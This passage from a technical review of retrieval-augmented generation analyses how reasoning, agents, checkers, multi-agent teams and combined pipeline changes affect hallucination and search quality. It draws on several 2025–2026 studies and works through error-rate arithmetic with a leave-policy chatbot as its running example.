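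Weaker detection also matters less if there are fewer errors to detect. On a set of science questions, chain-of-thought raised a small reasoning model's accuracy from 67% to 88%, but made its wrong answers harder to detect from its probabilities. The chance that a random wrong answer was rated less certain than a random right one fell from 78% to 70%. Even so, a detector would have to catch nearly two-thirds of the roughly 33 errors per 100 questions made without reasoning to match the 12 or so made with reasoning and no detector. The trade is worse where reasoning barely improves accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that matched the reference only from 79.4% to 81.6%.

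These experiments used open models, mostly small, and did not include retrieval. Checking the final answer against the passages should be less affected by this problem, because it doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds.

### When reasoning is worth using

In the error formula, reasoning should mainly lower h1, the error rate when the context is sufficient. The risk is that it raises h0, the error rate when it isn't. If it lowers h1 by a and raises h0 by b, the overall error rate falls only when

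**s > b / (a + b)**

As a hypothetical example, suppose reasoning cuts h1 from 5% to 3% but raises h0 from 50% to 60%. Reasoning then reduces total errors only if the search finds sufficient context for more than 83% of questions. At 80%, wrong answers rise from 14.0 to 14.4 per 100, while at 90% they fall from 9.5 to 8.7. Better retrieval therefore makes reasoning more useful, as does an abstention instruction that keeps b small.

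The size of a depends on how much the model has to work out. "How many weeks of leave can I take?" needs one passage, so reasoning has little to improve and may add a claim. "Can I start on the due date?" needs two rules and a comparison of dates, so chain-of-thought should help most with questions like this. The size of b depends on what the model does when it finds a gap or a contradiction. A false premise, a missing rule or two versions of a policy can lead the model to invent an explanation, particularly if its training never rewarded abstention.

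## Do agents and checking steps reduce errors?

Agents and checkers can each remove some errors, but they also add new ones. In the best direct comparison, an agent rewrote queries better than a fixed pipeline did but was worse at ranking the right passages first. In another study, a checker that removed unsupported claims also removed many sound ones. Dividing the work among several agents greatly improved results on one kind of task but made them much worse on another.

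### Four ways to arrange the work

```
Fixed pipeline:   question > rewrite > search > rerank > answer
Single agent:     question > (choose a step > read the result) > repeat
                  until the model stops > answer
With a checker:   question > search > draft > check >
                  accept, repair or refuse
Several agents:   question > coordinator > agents A, B and C >
                  coordinator > answer
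```

In a fixed pipeline, every question goes through the same steps in an order set by the builder. In *SoK*, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe agentic RAG as a loop around a working memory, which at first holds only the user's question. At each turn, the model reads the memory and chooses whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop. The result goes into the memory, and the loop runs until the model stops or reaches a limit. For instance, if the leave policy covers "eligible employees", an agent can run a second search for the definition of that term.

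A checker compares the draft answer with the retrieved passages, and the application then accepts the draft, repairs it or replaces it with a refusal. When there are several agents, a coordinator can split the question among them and merge their results, or each agent can answer the question and then debate the others.

Two systems that predate current agents introduced much of this. Self-RAG, by Asai and colleagues, trained a model to write special markers recording whether it needed to search, whether a passage was relevant and whether the passage supported what it had just written. In Corrective RAG, by Yan and colleagues, a small model graded the retrieved documents before the system drafted an answer. If the documents were poor, the system discarded them and searched the web. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) classes both as "enhanced" pipelines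 because they add steps to a basic pipeline without giving the model control of the whole process.

### How errors build up over several steps

Suppose a task takes ten dependent steps, each right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, all ten steps succeed 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls below s:

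**H = ln(s) / ln(p)**

where p is the accuracy of one step. For s = 50%, the limit is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%. Small gains per step therefore matter a great deal in long tasks and very little in a chatbot that searches once and answers.

Now add a checker that catches 80% of wrong steps but also rejects 10% of right ones. Its value depends on what the application does with a rejected step:

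| What happens to a rejected step | All ten steps right | Finished with an error | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0% |
| The model redoes it until the checker accepts it | 89.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| The model redoes it once, and the second try stands | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0% |
| The model edits it, fixing half of the wrong steps and spoiling 30% of the right ones | 54.7% | 45.3% | 0% |
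| The application gives up and abstains | 20.9% | 2.6% | 76.5% |

Redoing steps works well here, and false alarms mostly just cost extra attempts. Editing makes things worse than having no checker. If d is the share of errors that the checker catches, f its false alarm rate, r the chance that an edit fixes a wrong step and b the chance that it spoils a right one, each step succeeds with probability

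**p + (1 − p)·d·r − p·f·b**

Out of every 100 steps, this checker rejects an average of 4 wrong ones and 9.5 right ones, because far more of the steps are right. An editor therefore has to leave text that was already correct unchanged in nearly all cases. A more accurate application needs a checker with a lower false alarm rate.

The figures in the two "redo" rows also hold only if the second try is independent of the first. But the same search is likely to return the same passages, and the same model is likely to misread them in the same way. If the model repeats its mistake every time, redoing the step doesn't reduce errors.

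Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. A single step was easy for the models, but within 15 turns even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on later turns, and larger models were no less affected. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem, and GPT-5 with thinking could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn. These results are encouraging for current agents, but they don't give an error rate for RAG, because looking up and adding numbers is much simpler than interpreting a leave policy.

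A checker also needs information that the writer lacked or ignored. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they correct it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Stronger models aren't necessarily better at correcting themselves. In one comparison in the survey, the most accurate model fixed 16.7% of its own errors, while GPT-3.5, the weakest, fixed 26.8%, perhaps because its errors were easier to fix. Comparing a draft with the retrieved passages at least gives the checker information from outside the draft.

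### One agent against a fixed pipeline

Ferrazzi and colleagues compared an agent with an enhanced pipeline on four collections: financial questions (FiQA), general questions (Natural Questions, or NQ), posts from an English grammar forum (CQADupStack) and claims to verify against Wikipedia (FEVER). The agent's only tool was search, and it could search repeatedly or answer without searching.

They tested three retrieval decisions separately. The first was intent, or whether a question needed a search. The pipeline compared each question with examples of valid and invalid ones, while the agent decided for itself. For query rewriting, the pipeline always used HyDE, in which a model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches for text that resembles it. The agent could rewrite the query freely or leave it unchanged. To refine the results, the pipeline reranked the top 20 documents,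 while the agent could only search again.

The intent scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall. The other scores are NDCG@10, here on a scale from 0 to 100. "Basic RAG" always searches once with the original question.

| Test | Collection | Basic RAG | Enhanced pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | FiQA | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Intent | CQADupStack | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
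| Intent | FEVER | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Query rewriting | FiQA | 45.3 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Query rewriting | CQADupStack | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| Query rewriting | NQ | 43.7 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| Query rewriting | FEVER | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| Refining results | FiQA | 45.0 | 51.0 | 43.4 |
| Refining results | CQADupStack | 46.0 | 48.0 | 44.4 |

The agent judged intent slightly better than the pipeline on the two collections with a clear subject, and much worse on FEVER. Its recall on FEVER was 49.3%, so it failed to search for about half of the claims that needed it. An F1 of 64.6 with that recall implies a precision of about 94%, so it rarely searched without reason. This contradicts Ferrazzi and colleagues, who attribute the FEVER result to the agent often searching when it shouldn't have. Missed searches are more worrying than unnecessary ones in a RAG application, because a model that skips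 the search can answer only from memory. A leave chatbot can avoid missed searches by always searching, although this wastes a few searches on greetings.

In query rewriting, the agent beat the pipeline by 2.8 points on average, mostly because of its 7.8-point lead on NQ. Basic RAG beat both methods on FiQA and CQADupStack, so both kinds of rewriting did some harm there. Rewriting helped most on FEVER, whose claims don't look like questions.

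The pipeline was clearly better than the agent at refining results. In the table it uses both rewriting and reranking, but with reranking alone it still outscored the agent, by 48.0 to 43.9 on average. The agent searched again only 10% of the time, and when it did, 53% of the documents were the same as before. This is mainly a result about reranking, since a builder can give the agent a reranker too, as Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend.

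The agent used on average 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline, 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time. The reported extra cost was up to 3.6 times that of the pipeline. The study didn't measure hallucination, so it shows how an agent might change s, the chance of sufficient context, but not how it affects the answers.

### Searching for an answer that doesn't exist

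An agent that can keep searching may also be less likely to give up on a question it can't answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions were about the future, had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Nine models answered without searching and then with up to ten searches of Wikipedia.

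Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but Xie and colleagues report that abstention on the unanswerable ones fell by 12.8% in relative terms. Most of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Based on the figures for individual models, the other eight lost only about 2.5 percentage points on average, and Kimi-K2 gained slightly.

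They also varied o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first search, and accuracy leveled off after about seven. Abstention kept falling as the limit rose. Later searches barely changed s, while h0, the error rate without sufficient context, probably kept rising. A limit of two or three searches is a sensible starting point for a handbook, because a rule that hasn't turned up by then probably isn't in it.

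Xie and colleagues also found that models abstained more when the search results stated that the answer was unknown or the premise was wrong. A model is therefore less likely to make up an answer about splitting parental leave if the handbook says it can't be split than if the handbook doesn't mention splitting.

### Checking a draft and repairing it

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested what an application should do once it suspects a hallucination. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 test answers, and 80.8% of those flagged contained hallucinations. It missed another 203 answers that also contained them.

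Software split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. A verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and 3,014 claims scored below 50%. The researchers compared three repairs:

- Deletion removes the claim.
- Extraction replaces it with the closest matching piece of the source, or deletes it if the replacement fails a check.
- Generation asks a smaller model to rewrite it, then falls back on extraction and finally deletion.

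One answer said that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both details. Generation produced "She could face 15 years in prison", which is the ideal repair. Extraction also worked here, but in another answer it replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu.

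Three judge models then decided whether each whole answer still contained a hallucination. The last three columns show how far the share of such answers fell, in percentage points:

| Repair | Text kept | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 64.3% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Extraction | 74.8% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Generation | 80.1% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but their estimates of the benefit differ too much for any of them to be reliable. The Gemma judge flagged hallucinations in nearly every answer before and after repair, so its scores could hardly show an improvement. It accepted only 2.3% of the answers that people had marked as clean, and even the most lenient judge, Qwen, accepted only 25.6%. The Qwen judge was also the same model as the verifier. Its scores probably favored the repaired answers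 because the verifier had already removed the claims it rejected.

The verifier's false alarms are a bigger practical problem. Among the claims the researchers could match to human annotations, it caught 85.8% of the unsupported ones (1,035) but also flagged 1,549 supported ones, so only 40.1% of the flagged claims were unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers it received. The annotators may have missed some unsupported claims, but probably not enough to explain this many false alarms.

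Deletion also came first partly because the test favors it, since an empty answer contains no hallucinations. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful. For the leave chatbot, deleting "and you can split them into two blocks" from an otherwise correct answer clearly improves it, but deleting the notice requirement by mistake could cause an employee to lose her start date. When the verifier is this unreliable, showing the flagged claim with a link to the passage may be better than removing it.

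Checkers work much better when ordinary software can test the claim exactly. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address opens and, if not, whether the Wayback Machine, a web archive, has ever stored it. The models could check and correct their own citations over several rounds. The share of addresses that the tool confirmed as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

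The smaller GPT-5-nano used the same tool but kept producing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. A builder can have the application block any answer that fails the check, rather than rely on the model to correct it. In a handbook chatbot, similar software could confirm that a cited section exists.

### Several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team. They tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, keeping the tools and prompts the same and matching the computing budgets. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, office tasks, planning in the game Minecraft, software repair and command-line work.

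| Structure | Tasks completed | Extra turns | Failure rate compared with one agent | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | None | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 58% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 263% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and helpers | 46.3% | 285% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator, and helpers that also talk to each other | 45.2% | 515% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

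The last column shows error amplification, Kim and colleagues' estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the agents' logs. Their figure of 17.2 for independent agents doesn't mean that a team makes 17 times as many mistakes. They put the increase in failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Dividing the average failure rates gives a lower range, 0.98 to 1.18, shown in the fourth column. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict success by itself once they accounted for the other features of a team.

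The independent agents did worst because the system joined their outputs without comparing them. A majority vote might have done better, so this result doesn't count against every design in which agents work separately.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. A coordinator with helpers raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could study filings, news and operations at the same time. The same structure cut success in Minecraft planning from 56.8% to 28.2%, because each step depends on the last and the helpers used up the budget on jobs such as looking up a recipe that was already available. On web research, the task most like RAG, debate raised success from 31.8% to 34.7% and a coordinator made almost no difference.

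Teams of agents also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A chatbot that answers most leave questions correctly is well above that level, so a single agent is the better default, although the threshold comes from very different tasks. A team makes more sense for a question like "How does our leave policy compare with those of our five main competitors?", which can be split into separate searches.

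*From Spark to Fire* gives a condition for when an error will spread through a team instead of dying out. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), β is the rate at which agents pick up errors from each other, δ is the rate at which they drop them, and ρ(A) measures how densely the team is connected. Errors initially grow if

**β·ρ(A) > δ**

If five agents all read each other's messages and every link counts equally, ρ(A) is 4. For errors to die out, agents must then drop them more than four times as fast as they pick them up over any one link. If four helpers talk only to a coordinator, ρ(A) is 2. Fewer connections slow the spread, but a coordinator that accepts a false claim can still pass it to everyone.

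### Research agents and their citations

Research agents, often marketed as "deep research" tools, search many sources and write long reports with citations. This work is the most demanding test of agentic RAG, and the citations are often unreliable.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested agents running on 14 models. With the leading companies' models, at least 94% of the cited links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Among these models, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest and GPT-5 Mini lowest.

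They then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. These are the percentages of citations that supported their claims:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which is plausible, but their scoring may exaggerate how large the decline is. They apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. An agent that writes longer passages as it gathers more material would therefore score worse even if it cited just as carefully. The large gap between the two models also shows that more searching doesn't have to cause such a large decline.

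Some cited pages probably never existed. Rao and colleagues found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten systems from 2025, depending on the system, were dead and had no archived copy. The pooled rate was 10.7% for two research agents and 4.8% for ordinary models with search, but Google's agent accounts for that difference. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, which was lower than the rates for most of the ordinary models.

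Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors through three open-source systems, each with a coordinator and several helpers. The researchers compared each agent's output with its input to tell new mistakes from inherited ones. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation.

In AI-Q, agents that worked on one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. Of the extracts from single documents, 3.8% had a problem, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries of several search results and 70.8% of sentences in the notes that helpers wrote from them. The coordinator, which ran on a stronger model, made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences.

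Even so, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the coordinator. Roughly 30% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults, such as leaving out a source. The coordinator's share is high partly because the tracing starts with the final report and stops at the first mistake it finds. It therefore counts an error as the coordinator's even if a helper had already got the same fact wrong.

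Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on 50 questions. Telling the coordinator "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing the helpers' notes with the original extracts raised it to 69.7%. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so either gain could be due to chance, but the much lower error rate of single-document extracts also supports the second fix. Builders can apply the second fix to any multi-agent RAG application by passing the retrieved text along with each summary.

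Asking a research agent to review its own report is riskier. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports that Perplexity's Sonar agent revised after reviewing its own work had no citations left.

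## Do separate improvements add up when combined?

Improvements in search quality usually do not add up when combined. In the most detailed experiment, combining three changes in one pipeline produced less than 40% of the sum of their separate gains. The evidence on faithfulness is weaker, but it leans towards gains roughly adding up.

### Additive gains and interactions

Two improvements are additive if using both gives the sum of the gains from using each alone. Otherwise they interact, and the size of the interaction is

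**(gain from both) − (gain from A alone) − (gain from B alone)**

Take the leave chatbot with its 14% error rate. Its search finds sufficient context for 80% of questions, and it answers 5% of those and 50% of the rest wrongly. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the error rate to 9.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. A stricter prompt that cuts h0 from 50% to 20% lowers it to 8%, a gain of 6 points. Together they should gain 10.5 points and leave an error rate of 3.5%. But the error formula gives

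**e = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065**

The actual combined gain is 7.5 points, 3 points less than the sum of the separate gains (an interaction of −3 points). Better search leaves fewer questions on which the stricter prompt can help, and the stricter prompt makes each failed search less harmful. The 3-point shortfall is the product of the two changes, 0.1 × 0.3. Multiplying the relative improvements (32% fewer errors, then 43% fewer) predicts an error rate of 5.4%, which is still too low.

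Other pairs behave differently. These are error rates in percent:

| Changes | First alone | Second alone | Predicted by adding | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s to 0.9, h0 to 20% | 9.5 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| s to 0.9, h1 to 2.5% | 9.5 | 12.0 | 7.5 | 7.25 |
| h1 to 2.5%, h0 to 20% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The gains from lowering h1 and h0 add up exactly because the two changes affect different questions. Raising s and lowering h1 together gives slightly more than the sum of their separate gains, because better search lets more questions benefit from the lower h1.

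Real changes are harder to predict because they usually affect more than one of the three numbers. Two changes to the search can also fix some of the same failures. If a reranker alone would fix half of the failed searches and section headings alone would also fix half, using both could fix anywhere from half to all of them, depending on how many of the same searches they both fix.

### 167 configurations out of 30,720

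Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, measured such interactions on a large scale. They built LASAGNA, an open-source framework in which a researcher can swap one stage of a pipeline without disturbing the others, and varied eight stages:

| Stage | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Embedding model | 4 |
| Chunking | 4 |
| Text or links added before indexing | 4 |
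| Search (dense, or two kinds of hybrid) | 3 |
| Query rewriting | 5 |
| Reranking | 4 |
| Compression of the retrieved text | 2 |
| Checking step | 4 |

Multiplying these gives 30,720 configurations, which they estimated would cost more than $600,000 to run. They instead planned 242, using a D-optimal design, which chooses the combinations that let a regression estimate each effect most precisely. Of these, they completed 167, another 12 failed, and they dropped 63 that used a graph index after a separate test found that the index roughly doubled the delay without improving the search. They also scored 122 configurations for faithfulness and ran 138 more in smaller experiments.

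The search test used 93 questions and 5,132 documents on subjects including medicine, finance and science. The answer test used 56 other questions and added the documents that contained the evidence. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers and also judged their faithfulness. The original plan was for 2,300 questions per configuration, but limits on access to GPT-5.1 forced a large cut.

### Predicted and actual gains in search

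The baseline pipeline had an NDCG@10 of 0.412. Three changes helped most when Levy and colleagues made them one at a time:

| Change | Gain in NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Adding a reranker | 0.084 |
| Adding a 100-token prefix about the document to each chunk | 0.062 |
| Turning off MMR, which favors varied results | 0.046 |
| Sum of the three | 0.192 |
| Actual gain of a pipeline with all three | 0.071 |

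Adding the separate improvements together gives a predicted gain of 47%, but the combined pipeline, called Balanced, improved by only 17%. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72% of the predicted gain, with a median of 41%.

Levy and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap. A reranker already pushes down the off-topic passages that MMR lets in, so turning off MMR helps less when a pipeline has one. Their removal tests support this explanation, with the gain from turning off MMR falling from 0.046 in a simple pipeline to 0.029 in Balanced and 0.019 in the most elaborate pipeline.

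But overlap can't be the whole explanation. The reranker alone would have brought the baseline to 0.496, which is higher than Balanced's 0.483. Removing the reranker from Balanced lowered its score by 0.072, which erased its entire lead over the baseline, even though the pipeline still used the prefixes and left MMR off. If the gains from those two changes overlapped completely, the larger one should have remained. Neither did, so some other part of Balanced must have lowered the score.

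The drop from 47% to 17% reflects both real overlap between the improvements and differences between the Balanced pipeline and the parts tested separately. Balanced also rewrote queries with HyDE and reordered the retrieved passages, and its score rose slightly when the researchers removed either step. It seems to have used a different reranker from the one that gained 0.084, and the substitute scored 0.026 lower in a separate comparison. The finding that search gains shrink when combined is therefore better supported than the estimate of how much they shrink.

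Interactions between components can turn a gain into a loss. Late chunking, which embeds a document before splitting it, raised NDCG@10 from 0.460 to 0.493 with the embedding model BGE-large but lowered it from 0.459 to 0.361 with BGE-M3.

The interaction between two changes can also depend on the questions used. In one early test, combining a reranker with a different weighting of keyword and embedding search gained 0.110 less than the sum of the separate gains. On a second set of questions, the same combination gained 0.027 more than the sum. The combined effect of reranking and MMR was 0.058 below the sum of their separate effects on both sets.

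### Do faithfulness gains add up?

Levy and colleagues made a similar comparison for faithfulness. They started from a score of 0.692 and added the separate gains from a better embedding model (0.014), hierarchical chunking (0.036), hybrid search (0.018) and Speculative-RAG, which drafts answers and then verifies them (0.126), for a predicted score of 0.886, 28% above the starting score. The best pipeline they observed scored 0.911, 32% above it.

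The improvements seem to add up almost perfectly, but the best pipeline did not combine exactly those four changes, as they acknowledge. Picking the best result also favors luck. Individual answers' scores varied so widely that each configuration's average has a standard error of roughly 0.05. Even if all 113 configurations in this comparison had been equally good, the luckiest would probably have scored about 0.12 above the rest. The match between 28% and 32% is therefore very weak evidence that the improvements add up.

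Their formal test is more informative. Before running the experiments, they predicted that interactions between pairs of stages would explain at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness. The prediction failed, as interactions explained 4.0% in the analysis of individual answers. The figure rose to 42.8% when they first averaged the answers within each configuration and question set, but averaging inflates the interactions' share by removing most of the variation between answers. They treat the larger figure as a secondary check. For individual answers from configurations left out of the analysis, a model with the interactions predicted scores less accurately than one without them.

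A follow-up experiment tested every combination of five kinds of query rewriting and four kinds of checking, using 43 questions and three runs of each. The interaction between rewriting and checking was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but explained only 3.3% of the variation. This is below the 5% threshold set in advance for treating the effects as approximately additive.

Individual combinations can still matter when the average departure from the additive prediction is small. Splitting a question into sub-questions scored 4.7 points above the additive prediction when Speculative-RAG checked the result, and 5.0 points below it without a check. Splitting may retrieve more irrelevant text, which a checker can then filter out. But with 43 questions, these departures are only suggestive. The write-up also reports the range of average scores inconsistently, as 0.372 in one place and 0.200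 in another.

The case against adding up separate gains therefore rests mostly on the search results.

### The prompt behind the most faithful pipelines

Levy and colleagues also compared four complete pipelines. Balanced and Max-Reliable used an agent that checked its work over several rounds, whereas Speed and Standard answered directly:

| Pipeline | NDCG@10 | Faithfulness, own prompts | Faithfulness, same prompt | Exact match | Seconds per answer |
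|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.565 | 9.3% | 0.7 |
| Standard | 0.860 | 0.739 | 0.758 | 16.3% | 5.3 |
| Balanced | 0.840 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 13.2% | 12.3 |
| Max-Reliable | 0.804 | 0.916 | 0.687 | 10.1% | 14.2 |

The two agentic pipelines were far more faithful than Standard when each used its own prompt, but the prompts differed. The prompt for Speed and Standard was to answer in one concise sentence based only on the context. The prompt for the agentic pipelines was to cite a passage for each claim and to say so if the context was insufficient.

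That difference in wording is enough to explain the result. When the researchers ran the same questions with both prompts on a collection of 100,000 documents, the agentic prompt raised faithfulness by 0.161 to 0.175, a range that includes Balanced's 0.172 lead over Standard. When all four pipelines used the same prompt, Balanced's lead fell to 0.007 and Max-Reliable dropped below Standard.

A few sentences in the prompt raised faithfulness about as much as moving from Standard to a pipeline that took more than twice as long, which may be the study's most useful result for a builder. It isn't clear which sentences caused the gain. Levy and colleagues suggest that longer answers inflate the score, but in their own test on 50 questions, faithfulness was higher when they asked for one short sentence (0.823) than when they asked for detail (0.644). The request for citations and the permission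 to admit gaps are more likely causes, although no experiment tested them separately.

The more faithful pipelines had fewer answers that exactly matched the reference than Standard did. Exact match penalizes long answers, so this doesn't show that Standard was right more often, but Balanced's higher faithfulness isn't evidence that it was more accurate either.

The gain from changing the model also depended on the pipeline. With the same passages and prompt, replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised faithfulness by 0.184 for Speed, 0.075 for Standard, 0.027 for Balanced and 0.083 for Max-Reliable. Levy and colleagues conclude that a stronger model can partly replace a more elaborate pipeline. The large gain for Speed fits this conclusion, but Max-Reliable, the most elaborate of the four, gained slightly more than Standard.

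### Checks that discard evidence

An extra checking step can discard evidence that the search found. Levy and colleagues tested 17 versions of their answering pipeline on 43 questions, switching checks for hallucinations and answer quality on and off. In one case, a failed check prompted the pipeline to refine its evidence, and it discarded 14 of the 15 chunks it had retrieved. A leave chatbot could lose the notice rule in the same way, and the model would then have insufficient context even though the search had found the rule.

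They report that faithfulness was highest with both checks off, but the difference was tiny (0.905 against 0.894 with both on) and could easily be chance. Exact match rose from 9.3% without the checks to 18.6% with them, or from four questions to eight. The discarded chunks show how a check can do harm, but the averages don't show that these checks usually did.

### Search quality and faithfulness

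Across 113 configurations, the correlation between search quality (NDCG@10) and faithfulness was −0.01. About 6% of configurations combined strong search with weak faithfulness, and about 5% had the opposite pattern. Levy and colleagues conclude that builders must measure both.

The advice is sound, but the correlation doesn't show that good search is irrelevant to good answers, because an answer can be perfectly faithful and still useless. The researchers also measured search and faithfulness on different sets of questions, so a configuration could do well on search and badly on faithfulness just because the questions differed. Random error in both scores pulls the correlation towards zero too.

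Different stages seemed to matter for search quality and faithfulness. Search quality was most strongly associated with the embedding model and the text added to chunks. Faithfulness was most strongly associated with query rewriting and checking, partly because some options lowered it. Average faithfulness was 0.778 without query rewriting and 0.645 when the system split questions into parts. It was 0.691 without a checking step, 0.692 with Corrective RAG and 0.811 with Speculative-RAG.

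Small differences in these scores mean little because the judge, GPT-5.1, doesn't measure them reliably. Its scores correlated well with those of two human experts on 50 answers (0.83 and 0.77), but its correlation with Claude Opus 4.7 on 220 answers was only 0.44. The researchers also had two language models compare pairs of answers from 12 configurations, mostly pairs with similar scores. The models called 79% of the comparisons ties, and their ranking had a correlation of −0.36 with the original one.

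### The best pipeline for a larger collection

Levy and colleagues then enlarged the collection by adding documents that didn't answer the test questions. These are the NDCG@10 scores:

| Documents | Standard | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.510 | 0.504 |
| 15,000 | 0.509 | 0.496 |
| 25,000 | 0.496 | 0.508 |
| 50,000 | 0.456 | 0.488 |
| 100,000 | 0.450 | 0.471 |
| 200,000 | 0.432 | 0.491 |

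Standard performed better with up to 15,000 documents, and Balanced performed better from 25,000. At 200,000, Balanced was ahead by 13.7%. Levy and colleagues think Balanced did better on larger collections because it keeps more chunks, indexes documents at several levels and merges related results, which makes it less likely to miss the right passages as documents are added.

The collection size at which the lead changed is uncertain. The two smallest collections had only one run each, and the gaps at 15,000 and 25,000 documents are too small to distinguish from chance. In the main comparison, only the gap at 200,000 was statistically significant. A separate set of three runs at 50,000 also favored Balanced.

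The reversal also didn't hold on the other set of questions, used to test answers, where Standard still had better search results at 200,000 documents (0.789 to 0.757). So the best pipeline can depend on the size of the collection, but this experiment doesn't give a threshold that builders could use elsewhere. A staff handbook is much smaller than any of the collections tested, and a large company's shared drives could be larger than all of them.

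### The same change with different models

Hart and Weeger (2026), in *RAG-NIMBF*, looked at whether a change that helps one model also helps another. Their tool attaches to an existing RAG application and runs every combination of the settings that a builder lists. They tried it with 100 questions from SQuAD, passing 12 chunks to the model each time, and a large Qwen model that wasn't among those tested judged the answers. These are the average faithfulness scores for the five models with the fullest results:

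| Model | Concise template | Detailed template | Ordinary dense search | Search with MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-think | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The detailed template added 10 to 13 points for three models, 7 for Qwen3-32B and 1 for GPT-OSS-20B. A builder who tested the two templates only on GPT-OSS-20B would have concluded that the choice didn't matter.

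Hart and Weeger credit the gain to more detailed instructions, but it is the answers that the detailed template wants to be more detailed. Both templates tell the model to use only the context, and they differ in at least four other ways:

| | Concise template | Detailed template |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One short sentence | Full sentences |
| Reasoning | Forbidden | Included where relevant |
| Abstention | Exact wording supplied | Not mentioned |
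| Examples | Included | None |

Any of these could have changed the score. For example, a judge that scored refusals as unfaithful would penalize the template that invites them. In the example that Hart and Weeger print, the question is who wrote the music for *Star Wars* and the answer is "John Williams", with no passage. If anything, that might teach a model to answer from memory.

They also didn't measure whether the detailed answers were right more often. Word overlap with the reference answers fell by 10 to 22 points, as expected when the references are only a few words long.

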